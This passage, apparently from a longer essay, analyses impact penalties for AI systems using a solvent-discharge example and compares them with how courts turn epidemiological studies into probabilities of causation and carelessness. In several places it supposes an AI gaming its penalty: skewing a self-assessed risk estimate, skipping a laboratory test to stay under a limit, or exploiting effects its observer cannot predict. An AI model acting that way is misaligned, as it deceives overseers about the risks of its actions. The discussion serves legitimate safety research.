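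In a footnote, Stefánsson suggests that "Humean chances" could also answer Rowe. These are roughly the probabilities in the best overall summary of what happens in the world. Ball 13 could then have a 1 in 20 chance even if earlier causes fixed the draw, because a good summary wouldn't include the path of every ball. But designers who used such chances would have to specify how detailed the summary should be, which is similar to choosing a reference class.

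### When every probability is 0 or 1

If the world is deterministic and the observer knows everything, each resident's probability of developing cancer is either 0 or 1, both with the discharge and without it. The probability shift is 1 for a resident who develops cancer because of the discharge, −1 for one who avoids cancer because of it, and 0 for everyone else. Since R is the size of the shift, the penalty for any one resident is either 1,000 or 0. The penalty on the probability of harm therefore becomes a penalty on the difference the discharge makes to the outcome.

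If the solvent prevents no cancers, 300 of the 10,000 residents have a shift of 1, so the town's average shift is still 0.030 and the penalty is 30, as it was with the cohort's frequency. But if the designers had based the penalty on one randomly chosen resident, there would be a 97% chance that she was unaffected and that the AI could discharge the solvent without penalty.

A penalty on a single harm, such as cancer, might work very well if a perfect observer could tell the AI the probability of that harm before it acted. The observer could also identify the one dangerous solvent among the fifteen. Problems arise when the penalty extends to everything else the AI might change.

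### The breakfast that swings an election

The breakfast in Armstrong and Levinstein's election example, which they don't count as high impact, shows what goes wrong. Suppose that serving the voter apricots instead of biscuits raises the probability that she votes for Alice by 0.1. There is one chance in 10,000 that her vote decides the election. The probability that Alice wins therefore rises by 0.1/10,000 = 0.00001. An observer with more information will reach a different number:

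| What the observer knows | Shift in the probability that Alice wins | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The polls and the voter's habits | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Also that all the other votes will tie | 0.1 | 100 |
| Everything, in a deterministic world | 1 | 1,000 |

If the breakfast is worth 10 to the AI, it serves the apricots only under the first penalty. The perfect observer is right that the apricots changed the result, but she is too well informed to give the answer that Armstrong and Levinstein want.

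Elections are only one example of this. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can change the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. They too would count only predictable effects, but a perfect observer could predict every effect, so that rule would exclude nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein's first measure, the largest single difference in probability, would then fail completely. A perfect observer in a deterministic world would assign the maximum difference of 1 as soon as a single variable changed, so further changes would add nothing to the penalty. Serving apricots and poisoning the town would each carry a penalty of 1,000. A μ high enough to deter the AI from poisoning the town would also deter it from any other action of equal or lower task value that changed a variable.

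*Low impact* calls a related problem "chaotic permissiveness". Almost anything the AI does will eventually move all the air in the atmosphere, so it might as well move the air wherever suits it. Under the maximum measure, the penalty for steering the weather would be no larger than the penalty for disturbing it by accident.

Real randomness would reduce the problem. If some physical events have no determining cause, even an observer who knew every fact would be unsure about the future. Chaotic systems can amplify these random events just as they amplify the AI's movements, so the probability of rain on a given day next year might be almost the same whatever the AI does. But randomness helps less in the election example, because it has only a few hours between breakfast and the vote to have an effect.

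### Guessing an ideal estimator's output

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure with the ideal estimator, P, averages the AI's guesses about what P would output:

R = E′(|P(g|X, b) − P(g|¬X, b)|)

In the formula, let g be the event that Alice wins the election. Whether the apricots count as high impact then depends on b, the background information from before the AI was running, because P has unlimited computing power but doesn't automatically know every fact. If b contains only the polls and the voter's habits, P will also give a shift of about 0.00001. P then judges the evidential risk perfectly, and the breakfast remains low impact.

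If b contains the complete state of a deterministic world, P gives only zeros and ones, and the AI doesn't know which. An ordinary action can then be penalized even when the AI thinks it leaves a risk unchanged. Suppose the AI considers painting a fence, which it thinks would leave a resident's risk of cancer at 0.010. Over several decades, tiny disturbances from the painting might still change who falls ill. If the AI treats her health with and without the painting as independent, the probability that she develops cancer in exactly one of the two cases is 2 × 0.010 × 0.990 = 0.0198, so the penalty is 19.8.

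For the solvent, the AI's own estimates are 0.012 with the discharge and 0.010 without it. The same calculation gives 0.012 × 0.990 + 0.010 × 0.988 = 0.02176, a penalty of about 21.8. If each action is worth 10, the AI will neither discharge the solvent nor paint the fence. With the plain probability shift, the penalties would be 2 for the discharge and 0 for the painting, so the AI would paint the fence but also discharge the solvent.

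This measure refers to something objective, but the agent supplies every number. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, its guesses about P will average out to its own probabilities, because if it expected P to give a higher risk on average than its own estimate, it should already have raised that estimate.

Naiff and Goel leave out the absolute value when they restate the measure. Without it, the result for the solvent is the AI's own shift of 0.002, and the measure would reward the AI for making an event less likely. With it, the AI still assesses itself, but the measure also penalizes changes whose direction the AI can't foresee. Because the formula refers to P, the AI can also miscalculate R. If P would give 0.022 on the same background information, the AI's 0.012 is an error by the formula's standard, although the formula provides no way to detect it.

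Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that an ideal estimator with a full record of the future might always be able to tell that the AI had run. They therefore also propose giving it a random sample of the record and measuring what proportion it needs before the evidence favours one answer by about ten to one. An AI that had transformed the world would leave traces everywhere, so the estimator would need a smaller sample than it would for a less intrusive AI. They define R as this proportion, so R rises as the AI's impact falls, and a penalty would have to use something like 1 − R instead.

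Limiting the sample keeps the ideal estimator from detecting every trivial change, but it may also hide local harms. A random sample of facts about the whole world would probably contain few signs of 300 extra cancers in one town. The discharge could therefore look low-impact unless the designers limited the sample to facts about the town's health.

### How much the observer should know

John Oberdiek objected to Finkelstein that risk "just disappears" from an omniscient perspective. Bowen, who defends her on this point, replies that someone can be fully informed before an event without knowing how it will turn out. In his example, a man wants a slice of cherry pie but has an allergy that causes a reaction half the time. An observer who knows about the allergy and how often it causes a reaction still sees a 50% risk. The risk disappears only if the observer also knows whether this slice will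 cause a reaction.

For the solvent, the corresponding observer would know its chemistry, who smokes and who drinks from the well, but not who will fall ill. But Bowen acknowledges that in a deterministic world, someone who knew all the earlier facts might be able to work out the result. He suggests that the observer could be reasonably informed rather than fully informed. Her probability would then be an evidential risk, and designers would again have to decide what evidence a reasonable observer should have.

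The observer should at least know everything the AI knows. Suppose the AI can predict that apricots will make Alice win, and serves them for that reason. This act clearly has a high impact, but an observer who has only the polls would impose a penalty of 0.01. An AI that was much better at prediction than the observer could change a great deal through effects that looked to her like chance.

This minimum rises as the AI becomes more capable. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, an agent that predicts well has a stronger incentive to do nothing, because it foresees more of the changes its actions cause. They advise against limiting its predictions, since the agent needs them to avoid harm. They want the penalty to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so that causing a hurricane counts but slightly changing the weather doesn't. That would make a well-informed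 observer much safer to use, but designers would have to specify which changes are bad, and impact penalties were meant to spare them most of that work.

Designers who care only about cancer have already narrowed the penalty by choosing that variable. They can let the ideal observer know about every leaking valve and every well without deterring the AI from everyday tasks such as serving breakfast. But they still can't let the observer foresee every accidental effect on who gets cancer, because a penalty that counted each changed case could stop the AI from painting a fence.

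## How courts draw a probability from epidemiological studies

Suppose the AI discharges the solvent, and a resident who later develops cancer sues the company that owns the plant. An ideal observer might know whether the solvent caused her cancer, but a court has to decide from studies of other people and from experts who may disagree. She has to prove general causation, meaning that the solvent can cause her kind of cancer, and specific causation, meaning that it caused hers. She may also have to prove that the company was careless. In an American civil case, she has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers usually translate as a probability above 50%.

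### From a study to a cause

Three kinds of scientist might testify for her. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), a chapter in the handbook on scientific evidence for American federal judges, describes what each contributes. Exposure scientists work out how much of a substance entered people's bodies, toxicologists study its effects on animals and human cells, and epidemiologists look for a change in the rate of disease among people exposed to it.

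Epidemiologists can't give people a suspected poison, so they mostly compare people who happened to be exposed to it with people who weren't. In a cohort study, they follow both groups, count how many people in each fall ill, and divide the exposed group's rate of disease by the unexposed group's to get the relative risk (RR). The first edition of the handbook, the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (1994), gives an example in which 40 of 100 exposed people and 10 of 100 unexposed people fall ill. The relative risk is 0.4/0.1 = 4, the same as for the cohort in the solvent example.

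Cancers can take decades to appear, so researchers often do a case-control study instead of waiting. They start with people who already have the disease, find a similar group without it, and compare how many in each group had been exposed. In the manual's example, 4 of 10 patients and 20 of 100 healthy people were exposed. The odds of having the disease were therefore (4 × 80)/(6 × 20) = 2.67 times as high with the exposure as without it. This odds ratio is close to the relative risk if the disease is rare. For the solvent, the odds ratio would be about 4.1 and the relative risk is 4.0.

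A raised relative risk shows that the exposure and the disease occur together, but something else may explain the link. In 1981, Brian MacMahon and colleagues reported an association between drinking coffee and pancreatic cancer. Smoking causes pancreatic cancer, and most smokers drink coffee, so smoking could have produced the association even if coffee was harmless. When they looked at smokers and nonsmokers separately, the risk still rose with coffee consumption, particularly in women. Smoking could also distort a study of the solvent if the residents downstream smoked more than the comparison group.

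Once they have looked for such errors, epidemiologists judge whether the association is causal. They consider how strong it is, whether the exposure came before the disease, whether other studies agree, whether larger doses bring more disease, and whether the effect makes biological sense. Smokers' risk of lung cancer is about ten times that of nonsmokers, and it is hard to imagine an error large enough to account for that. Error can more easily account for a small relative risk. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) cites a report that several epidemiologists wanted a relative risk of at least 3 before they would seriously consider a causal relationship. If a study of the solvent found a relative risk of 1.2, which is what the AI's estimate implies, the resident might lose on general causation before the court considered whether the solvent caused her own cancer.

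### The fraction of cases due to the exposure

Studies of groups don't show which members fell ill because of the exposure. Green and colleagues say that using such studies to decide what caused one person's disease is "beyond the limits of epidemiology". Courts still use them this way because they have to reach a verdict.

The usual method starts with the rate of disease among exposed people, Iₑ, and the rate among unexposed people, I_c. If the exposure is a cause and the groups are otherwise alike, the exposure accounts for the difference, Iₑ − I_c. As a fraction of all the disease among exposed people, this is

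(Iₑ − I_c)/Iₑ

Dividing the top and bottom by I_c, and writing RR for Iₑ/I_c, gives

(RR − 1)/RR

Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction. It is zero when RR = 1. It reaches one half when RR = 2, because the exposure then causes as many cases as everything else combined, and it is above one half for any higher relative risk. A few diseases, such as asbestosis, occur only after a particular exposure, so their background rate is zero and the fraction is 1.

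The court applies the group figures to the resident by treating her as a random draw from the exposed people with cancer. The attributable fraction is then the probability that the solvent caused her disease. A relative risk above 2 makes causation by the solvent more likely than not, and lawyers call this rule the doubling test.

| Whose estimate | Relative risk | Cancers in a town of 10,000 | Cancers due to the solvent | Attributable fraction | More likely than not? |
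| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% | No |
| Outside toxicologist | 2.2 | 220 | 120 | 55% | Yes |
| Cohort followed for decades | 4.0 | 400 | 300 | 75% | Yes |

If the court applied the test strictly, the resident would lose on the agent's estimate and win on either of the other two. The impact penalty's threshold of 0.020 divided the three estimates the same way, but only because it happened to be twice the baseline risk.

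The two calculations can disagree because the penalty depends on the difference between the risks, while the attributable fraction depends on their ratio. Suppose a discharge raises the risk of a very rare cancer from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The penalty is only 0.2, so the AI goes ahead. Two extra people in the town fall ill, and each of the three patients can claim a 67% probability that the discharge was the cause. Suppose instead that a discharge would raise the risk of a common disease from 0.30 to 0.35. The penalty is 50, which would stop the AI. The discharge would cause 500 extra cases, but the attributable fraction would be only 14%, so no patient could pass the doubling test.

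Compensation is also all or nothing. At a relative risk of 2.1, the town has 210 cancers, 110 of them due to the solvent, and the company could have to pay for all 210. At 1.9, it has 190 cancers, 90 of them due to the solvent, and the company pays for none. A company with an estimate of 1.9 has little reason to fund another study, much like the AI that skipped a laboratory test to stay under a fixed limit. Some critics, including the American judge Richard Posner, would make the company pay each patient in proportion to the probability of causation. It would then pay the equivalent of 90 full awards at 1.9 and 110 at 2.1, which is close to how a linear impact penalty works. Green and colleagues knew of no court that had adopted this rule in toxic substance cases by 2011.

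### How courts have used the doubling test

American courts had applied this reasoning to many products by the early 1990s, including the swine flu vaccine, an intrauterine device and the herbicide Agent Orange. They disagreed about how conclusive it was. A relative risk above 2 might be enough evidence for a judge to send a case to the jury without being required of every plaintiff.

The best-known cases concerned Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy that some families blamed for birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1995, after the Supreme Court had sent the case back, that the families had to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court was more cautious in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* in 1997. It accepted a rational link between a doubled risk and the "more likely than not" standard, but declined to treat a relative risk of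 2.0 as decisive on its own. It also required a plaintiff to show that she resembled the people in the studies.

Other courts allowed plaintiffs to succeed with a relative risk of 2.0 or less. In 1992 the Second Circuit reversed a New York trial court that had required a relative risk above 2.0 in asbestos litigation. In 2002 a federal court in New Jersey wrote that a relative risk of 2.0 was "not so much a password to a finding of causation" as one piece of evidence. A court in Kansas rejected the threshold the same year, adding that even a relative risk above 2.0 might not be enough.

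The Federal Judicial Center's handbook for judges also changed. In the first edition's guide to epidemiology, Linda Bailey, Leon Gordis and Michael Green called a relative risk above 2.0 "the threshold" for finding that an exposure had probably caused a plaintiff's disease. They added that other evidence about the plaintiff could raise or lower the probability, and that a few courts had accepted a lower relative risk. By the third edition, Green and colleagues attributed this reasoning to "some courts" and listed conditions that had to hold before it could be used. They also stressed that the threshold came from courts and legal commentators, and that epidemiologists would not ask whether an agent caused a particular person's disease.

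Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025) is the current version. Every earlier guide in it has new authors or extensive revisions.

The UK Supreme Court took a different approach in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* in 2011. Enid Costello, who had worked in the office of a steel drum factory, died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The trial judge found that asbestos at the factory had raised her risk 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere. That is a relative risk of 1.18 and an attributable fraction of 15%, so the claim would have failed the doubling test. It succeeded under a special rule in English law for mesothelioma, which makes an employer liable if its negligence materially increased the risk. Under that rule, a relative risk as low as the one the AI's estimate implies could be enough.

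Because of the special rule, the court didn't need the doubling test to decide the case, but the judges discussed it anyway. Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, point out that the judges disagreed about the test and did not reject it as a matter of law. UK lawyers have continued to refer to it.

The mesothelioma rule is closer to an impact penalty than the doubling test is, because it makes an employer liable for increasing a risk. But there is no claim unless someone has fallen ill, whereas an impact penalty would also apply if a resident faced the same increase and stayed healthy.

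### When exposure hastens a disease

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in 2000 that the attributable fraction can be much lower than the probability of causation. The fraction counts only the extra cases, but an exposure may also bring forward cases that would have happened later.

Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people not exposed to a solvent, 100 develop a certain cancer before the age of 70 and another 50 develop it between 70 and 75. In a similar town, the solvent makes each of these cancers appear five years sooner, so 150 people develop it before 70. A study that ends at that age finds a relative risk of 1.5, and the formula attributes only 50 of the 150 cancers, or 33%, to the solvent, although it hastened all of them. If the researchers had followed everyone until death, they would have found about the same number of cancers in both towns, which gives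 a relative risk close to 1 and an attributable fraction close to zero, even though every patient in the exposed town had lost five healthy years because of the solvent.

Green and colleagues agree that studies of most chronic adult diseases can't distinguish a hastened case from a new one, and that if the exposure does hasten the disease, the relative risk understates the probability that it did so in a given person. Birth defects are an exception, since nobody would have developed one later without the exposure. The doubling test was therefore better justified in the Bendectin cases than it would be for the solvent.

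Hastening a disease arguably does less harm than causing one that would never have occurred. A company that makes a plaintiff's back pain start earlier than it otherwise would have owes her less than one that causes a lifetime of it, and a court can reflect this in the damages. This is a reason to award the resident less, but a strict doubling test would give the resident nothing.

A better defence is that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and the study alone shows only that the solvent caused the extra cases. It may also have hastened all of the other cases, or none of them. The attributable fraction is therefore the minimum probability that the solvent harmed her, assuming that the study is sound and she is typical of the people in it. In the solvent example, the probability could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. This supports letting plaintiffs win when the relative risk is above 2.0,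 because the minimum is then above 50%. It gives less support to a rule that they must lose when the relative risk is below 2.0, because the probability could be 90% even when the minimum is 33%.

Michael Green has offered a separate reason for such a rule. He argues that observational studies are too imprecise to measure small increases in risk, so an association below 2.0 may be noise. This is a reasonable worry about general causation, but it depends on the quality of the studies. Several large studies that all found 1.8 might be more convincing than one small study that found 2.5.

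### Fitting the group's number to one person

The fraction can also be wrong for a plaintiff who differs from the people in the study. A court has to choose a reference class for her, and an average can hide large differences. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. If both groups have the same background rate, the attributable fraction is 80% in the first group and 9% in the second. A court that used the average of 33% would reject claims from people in the first group, even though the exposure caused most of their cancers.

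Causes can also multiply each other's effects. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but people exposed to both have 50 to 60 times the usual risk. A study of smokers who never worked with asbestos is therefore a poor guide to the cause of an asbestos worker's cancer, even if he smoked.

A plaintiff can sometimes raise her probability above the group's by ruling out other causes. Suppose that inherited genes account for half of the background cases of her cancer, whether or not people drink the solvent. If tests show that she doesn't carry these genes, her background risk is 0.005 instead of 0.010. A relative risk of 1.5 means that the solvent adds 0.005, so the solvent and the remaining causes are equally likely. Any relative risk above 1.5 would make the solvent the more likely cause. With the AI's estimate, the solvent adds only 0.002, so she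 would have to rule out more than four-fifths of the background risk.

Lawyers call this process of elimination differential diagnosis, although doctors use that term for identifying a disease rather than its cause. It works only after the plaintiff has proved general causation, which here means that the solvent can cause cancer. Without that proof, ruling out smoking and genes would leave the cancer unexplained.

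Most courts don't insist on epidemiology. In *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), a federal appeals court accepted an expert's opinion although no epidemiological study existed. The plaintiff had reacted quickly to a substance at work, and the way his symptoms changed when the exposure stopped and resumed was consistent with the substance causing them. That kind of evidence is very strong for a rash or a headache, but a resident with cancer can't find out whether the solvent caused it by no longer drinking it.

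### Screening the experts

A jury hears an expert's estimate only if the judge admits it. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), courts used to apply the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which was whether scientists generally accepted the expert's approach. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court held that Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the judge to decide whether the testimony is reliable. The Court suggested considering whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

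The present rule requires a qualified expert's opinion to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Under the last requirement, a court can exclude an expert even if the study behind the opinion is sound. In litigation over the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex, a court would not let an expert use the relative risk for people on a high dose to explain illness in people who had taken half as much. The same objection might apply to a toxicologist who based the figure of 0.022 on workers whose water contained far more solvent than the resident's.

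An amendment to Rule 702 that took effect on December 1, 2023, explicitly requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements. The IADC, an association of defence lawyers, reports in its *Rule 702 Sustainability Committee Newsletter* (2023) that the committee responsible for the rule believed many federal courts had not been screening experts properly. The amendment also clarifies that judges should check that experts don't claim more than their methods support. An expert relying on a relative risk of 2.2 could perhaps testify that the solvent probably caused the resident's cancer, but not that it certainly did.

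The more-likely-than-not standard therefore applies twice, to different claims. The judge may find it 60% probable that the toxicologist's method is reliable and admit her testimony, and the jury may then decide that the solvent probably didn't cause the cancer. Judges are also not supposed to choose between sound opinions. If the company's expert estimates a relative risk of 1.2 and the resident's expert estimates 2.2, both using reliable methods, the jury hears both experts.

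Expert witnesses work for one side, so they may have a reason to skew their estimates, as the AI does under a self-assessed penalty. When the Ninth Circuit reconsidered *Daubert*, it gave weight to whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. The families' experts had done theirs for the Bendectin litigation, no other scientists had reviewed it, and they had not explained their methods. The judges complained that they had been given "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", and excluded the testimony. An AI that reported a risk of 0.012 without evidence that others could check would provide even less support for its estimate than these experts did, because it would also lack their qualifications.

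Courts still disagree about how closely judges should examine an expert's reasoning. In the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), parents claimed that acetaminophen (paracetamol) taken during pregnancy had caused autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in their children. The trial judge excluded all five of the parents' original experts (Cote, 2024). On July 13, 2026, the appeals court threw out rulings that had excluded four of the parents' experts and sent the cases back (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Vacates Expert Exclusions, Restores Suits In Acetaminophen-Autism MDL*, 2026). A summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, describes the decision as an attempt to limit overzealous screening by directing judges to "strike a middle-ground".

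In *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, Alexander (2026) objects that the court asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted, when it should have asked whether the experts had applied those methods reliably and had enough evidence. The text of the rule supports him to the extent that it requires both. But a judge who checks every inference an expert makes will end up replacing the expert's estimate with her own, and few judges are epidemiologists. On appeal, the court decided only whether a jury could hear the experts, not whether acetaminophen causes either condition.

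### Whose probability the court uses

The resulting probability is an evaluator's estimate. It starts with frequencies that researchers have observed in groups. An expert then judges whether the exposure caused the differences between them and how well the group studied matches the plaintiff. The judge screens the expert's evidence and reasoning, and the jury decides whether to believe the result. Everyone involved can ask what the estimate is based on.

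The probability courts draw from epidemiological studies is not an ideal observer's. Epidemiologists speak of a "true association" between an exposure and a disease, which the Federal Judicial Center's manual defines as what a perfect study might find, but the manual notes that no such study exists. Even knowing the true association would not settle an individual case. In a deterministic world, a perfect observer would give every claim a probability of 0 or 1 and would not need a 50% threshold.

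The court's number expresses a degree of belief about a single case, not only a frequency. Green and colleagues illustrate this with a box in which 60% of the balls are blue. Someone draws a ball and hides it behind a screen. A statistician who uses "probability" only for frequencies would refuse to say that this ball has a 60% probability of being blue, because it is either blue or it isn't. Anyone who does say so is expressing a degree of belief about that ball, based on what they know about the box. A jury also goes from a frequency to a belief about a single case when it moves from "75% of these cancers are due to the solvent" to "the solvent probably caused hers".

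The solvent example uses 0.040 as the objective risk, but in court that figure would be the result of just one study. The company's expert could argue that the exposed residents smoked more than the comparison group, that the researchers had misjudged how much solvent the residents drank, or that the plaintiff was unlike the residents studied.

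## What the defendant could have known and what experts know at trial

In tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injuries, courts judge carelessness by what the defendant should have foreseen when it acted, and causation by the evidence available at trial. The cohort's figure of 0.040 would therefore help the resident prove that the solvent caused her cancer, but not that the company was careless, because nobody had that figure when the AI opened the valve.

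The defendant's conduct and the trial can be decades apart. Green and colleagues mention studies published in the 1950s by Richard Doll, Austin Bradford Hill and others that linked smoking to lung cancer. An expert could use those studies to argue that cigarettes a man smoked in 1935 caused his cancer, but they would be little evidence of what a careful manufacturer could have known in 1935.

### The reasonable person's estimate

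The usual test of carelessness goes back to an English case, *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. People warned him over several weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay ignited and the fire destroyed the cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and that he should not have to pay for lacking the highest intelligence. The court replied that a standard based on each person's own judgement would be too variable to use, and asked instead whether Menlove had been as cautious as a person of ordinary prudence.

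In the solvent example, this test rules out the agent's estimate. If a careful operator would have found the evidence for a risk of 0.022, the company could not defend itself by proving that its AI sincerely believed the risk was 0.012.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand wrote the standard as a formula. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour, while the employee whose job was to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand compared B, the burden of keeping someone aboard, with P, the probability that the barge would break away, multiplied by L, the loss if it did. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

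B < P × L

The court decided that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

Holding the solvent back is the precaution, and it gives up 10 units of task value. If L is 1,000 and P is the probability shift that the precaution would prevent, then P × L equals the penalty μR. Under Hand's formula, discharging the solvent is careless when the shift exceeds 0.010, which is also when an impact penalty would stop it, so the penalty in effect applies the formula in advance.

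Hand did not say whose probability P was, and he never put a number on it. But he pointed out that January days were short, that wartime traffic kept tugs moving barges around the harbour, and that someone might well do careless work in the rush. The barge's owner could have known all this beforehand. P is therefore closest to an evaluator's estimate based on the evidence a reasonable person would have had at the time.

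The resident wins a negligence claim only if both probabilities are high enough. Suppose a careful toxicologist would have estimated a risk of 0.019 on the day of the discharge. P × L would have been 9, so the company was not careless, and she loses even if the cohort data later show a 75% probability that the solvent caused her cancer. Suppose instead that the careful estimate was 0.022 but later research put the risk at 0.011. The company was careless, but she probably loses on causation because the attributable fraction is only 9%.

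In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey noted in 1987 a common complaint that the negligence test is unfair to victims of pollution, who have to prove that the harm was likely and serious enough to justify the cost of precautions. The same court had ruled in 1983 that disposing of toxic waste is abnormally dangerous, which makes a landowner strictly liable for the damage. A resident who sued over the solvent in New Jersey might not have to prove carelessness.

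### Dangers that nobody could have known

Within two years, New Jersey's highest court gave different answers on whether a company should be strictly liable for a danger that no one could have discovered.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered six lawsuits by workers, or their survivors, over asbestos exposure dating back as far as the 1930s. The plaintiffs argued that the manufacturers should have warned the workers. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos was dangerous only to textile mill workers, who breathed in far more dust than insulation installers. The court assumed this was true but ruled that it was no defence, because strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and asbestos without a warning was unsafe whatever anyone knew. The court treated the manufacturers as if they had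 known of the danger, and it admitted in a footnote that this was a legal fiction.

The judges gave practical reasons too. Manufacturers can insure themselves and include the cost in their prices, so the people who profit from a product or use it share the cost of the injuries. Scientific knowledge of a product's dangers depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research, and companies have a reason to spend more if they must pay for dangers they failed to discover. A trial about what scientists could have discovered in a given year would require experts in the history of science to speculate, perhaps about what scientists would have found if the industry had spent more. The court doubted that juries could follow such testimony.

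The second case, *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), concerned an antibiotic. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her teeth turned grey. The manufacturer, Lederle, said it had not known of this side effect. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about, given the information reasonably available or obtainable when it distributed the product. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," the court wrote. It restricted *Beshada* to its own circumstances but did not overrule it.

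Lederle still lost the appeal. The trial judge had considered only what the company knew or should have known in 1960. But on November 16, 1962, Lederle had written to the Food and Drug Administration proposing a warning about discoloured teeth for all its tetracyclines, the antibiotic group that includes Declomycin. It went on selling Declomycin without that warning for most of 1963. The court ordered a new trial because even if Lederle was blameless for the 1960 doses, it could be responsible for making the discolouration worse in 1963.

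*Feldman* has become the general rule in New Jersey, and the state's jury instructions quote it on who must prove what the manufacturer could have known. In *Becker v. Baron Bros* (1994), the Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed a ruling that had used *Beshada* to declare that every asbestos product without a warning was defective. But *Beshada* still applies to asbestos, and the court restated that case's holding in a 2020 opinion.

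By analogy, *Feldman* would hold the company in the solvent case to the figure a well-informed expert could have reached when the AI opened the valve. *Beshada* would treat the company as if it had known the 0.040 figure at the time.

### Defendants who avoid learning

If liability depends on what a company knew, the company has a reason to remain ignorant. One legal answer is the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the company was wilfully blind to the competitor's patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

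The doctrine of wilful blindness would probably not cover the AI that skipped a laboratory test to stay under a fixed limit. The doctrine applies to defendants who already suspect the truth, and the AI thought the test had only a 0.1 probability of revealing a danger, which is not a high probability. An agent can gain from avoiding evidence long before it suspects anything.

A duty to test covers more cases because it doesn't depend on the defendant's suspicions. The court in *Feldman* held manufacturers to the standard of an expert in their field. They have to keep up with scientific discoveries, and those whose products affect public health may have to find out for themselves what happens to users. A manufacturer may also have to run tests, according to a legal treatise the court quoted. Information from non-experts counts too, so a company that received many complaints about a drug could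 not use the lack of a published scientific study to plead ignorance.

We can also use Hand's formula to work out how much testing is enough. In the example with the free test, an untested discharge carried an expected penalty of 8 under the linear formula. Testing removed this penalty, but the AI lost 1 unit on average because a bad result would stop the discharge. A careful operator would therefore have given up as much as 7 units to run the test.

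The question is harder if the defendant never ran the test. The evaluator would like to treat the AI as having known whatever the test would have shown, but she may have to run it herself to find out. The court in *Feldman* handled this problem by making the manufacturer prove that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable. It reasoned that the manufacturer is the expert, often does its own testing, and sells the product for profit. Under that rule, a company that kept no records would have difficulty winning.

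### A raised risk without a disease

The resident discussed so far had cancer. In *Ayers*, 339 residents of Jackson Township sued before anyone claimed to have fallen ill. Twelve chemicals had leaked from the township's landfill into their wells, and a toxicologist identified four as known carcinogens. The residents sought damages for their increased risk of disease and for the cost of annual medical examinations to detect it early. The jury awarded them about $15.9 million, including $8.2 million for the examinations.

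The toxicologist testified that the residents had an increased risk of cancer, but he couldn't say by how much because scientists didn't know how the chemicals interacted. The court accepted that a significantly increased risk was an "injury" under the statute governing claims against public bodies, but it refused damages for a risk that nobody had quantified because juries would have had to put a price on diseases that might never occur. A dissenting judge objected that courts already compensate people for injuries that are hard to measure, such as invasions of privacy. The majority replied that those events have at least happened by the time of trial.

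*Ayers* left open whether residents could recover if they proved that disease was reasonably probable. Two years later, in *Mauro v. Raymark Industries*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey (1989) required a plaintiff claiming for increased risk of cancer to prove that he would probably develop it. Few healthy people can meet this standard. After the solvent discharge, a resident's risk of cancer is 0.040 on the cohort's figure, and even for smokers on the riverside well it is 0.330, so none of them could show that she will probably fall ill. Yet for a resident who already has cancer, the same figure of 0.040 gives a 75% probability of causation.

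The court treated the medical examinations differently, because the residents would have to pay for them even if they never fell ill. In an example it borrowed from a federal appeals court, a motorbike knocks a man down and his doctors order tests for head injuries. The tests find nothing, but the rider should still pay for them. A claim for medical monitoring needs reliable expert testimony that the examinations are reasonable and necessary. The experts have to consider how toxic the chemicals are, how much of them people were exposed to, how serious the possible diseases are, how much the exposure increased the chance of disease, and how useful an early diagnosis would be. They don't have to show any particular probability of disease, and the court thought monitoring could be justified even if the risk of cancer was only slightly above the national average.

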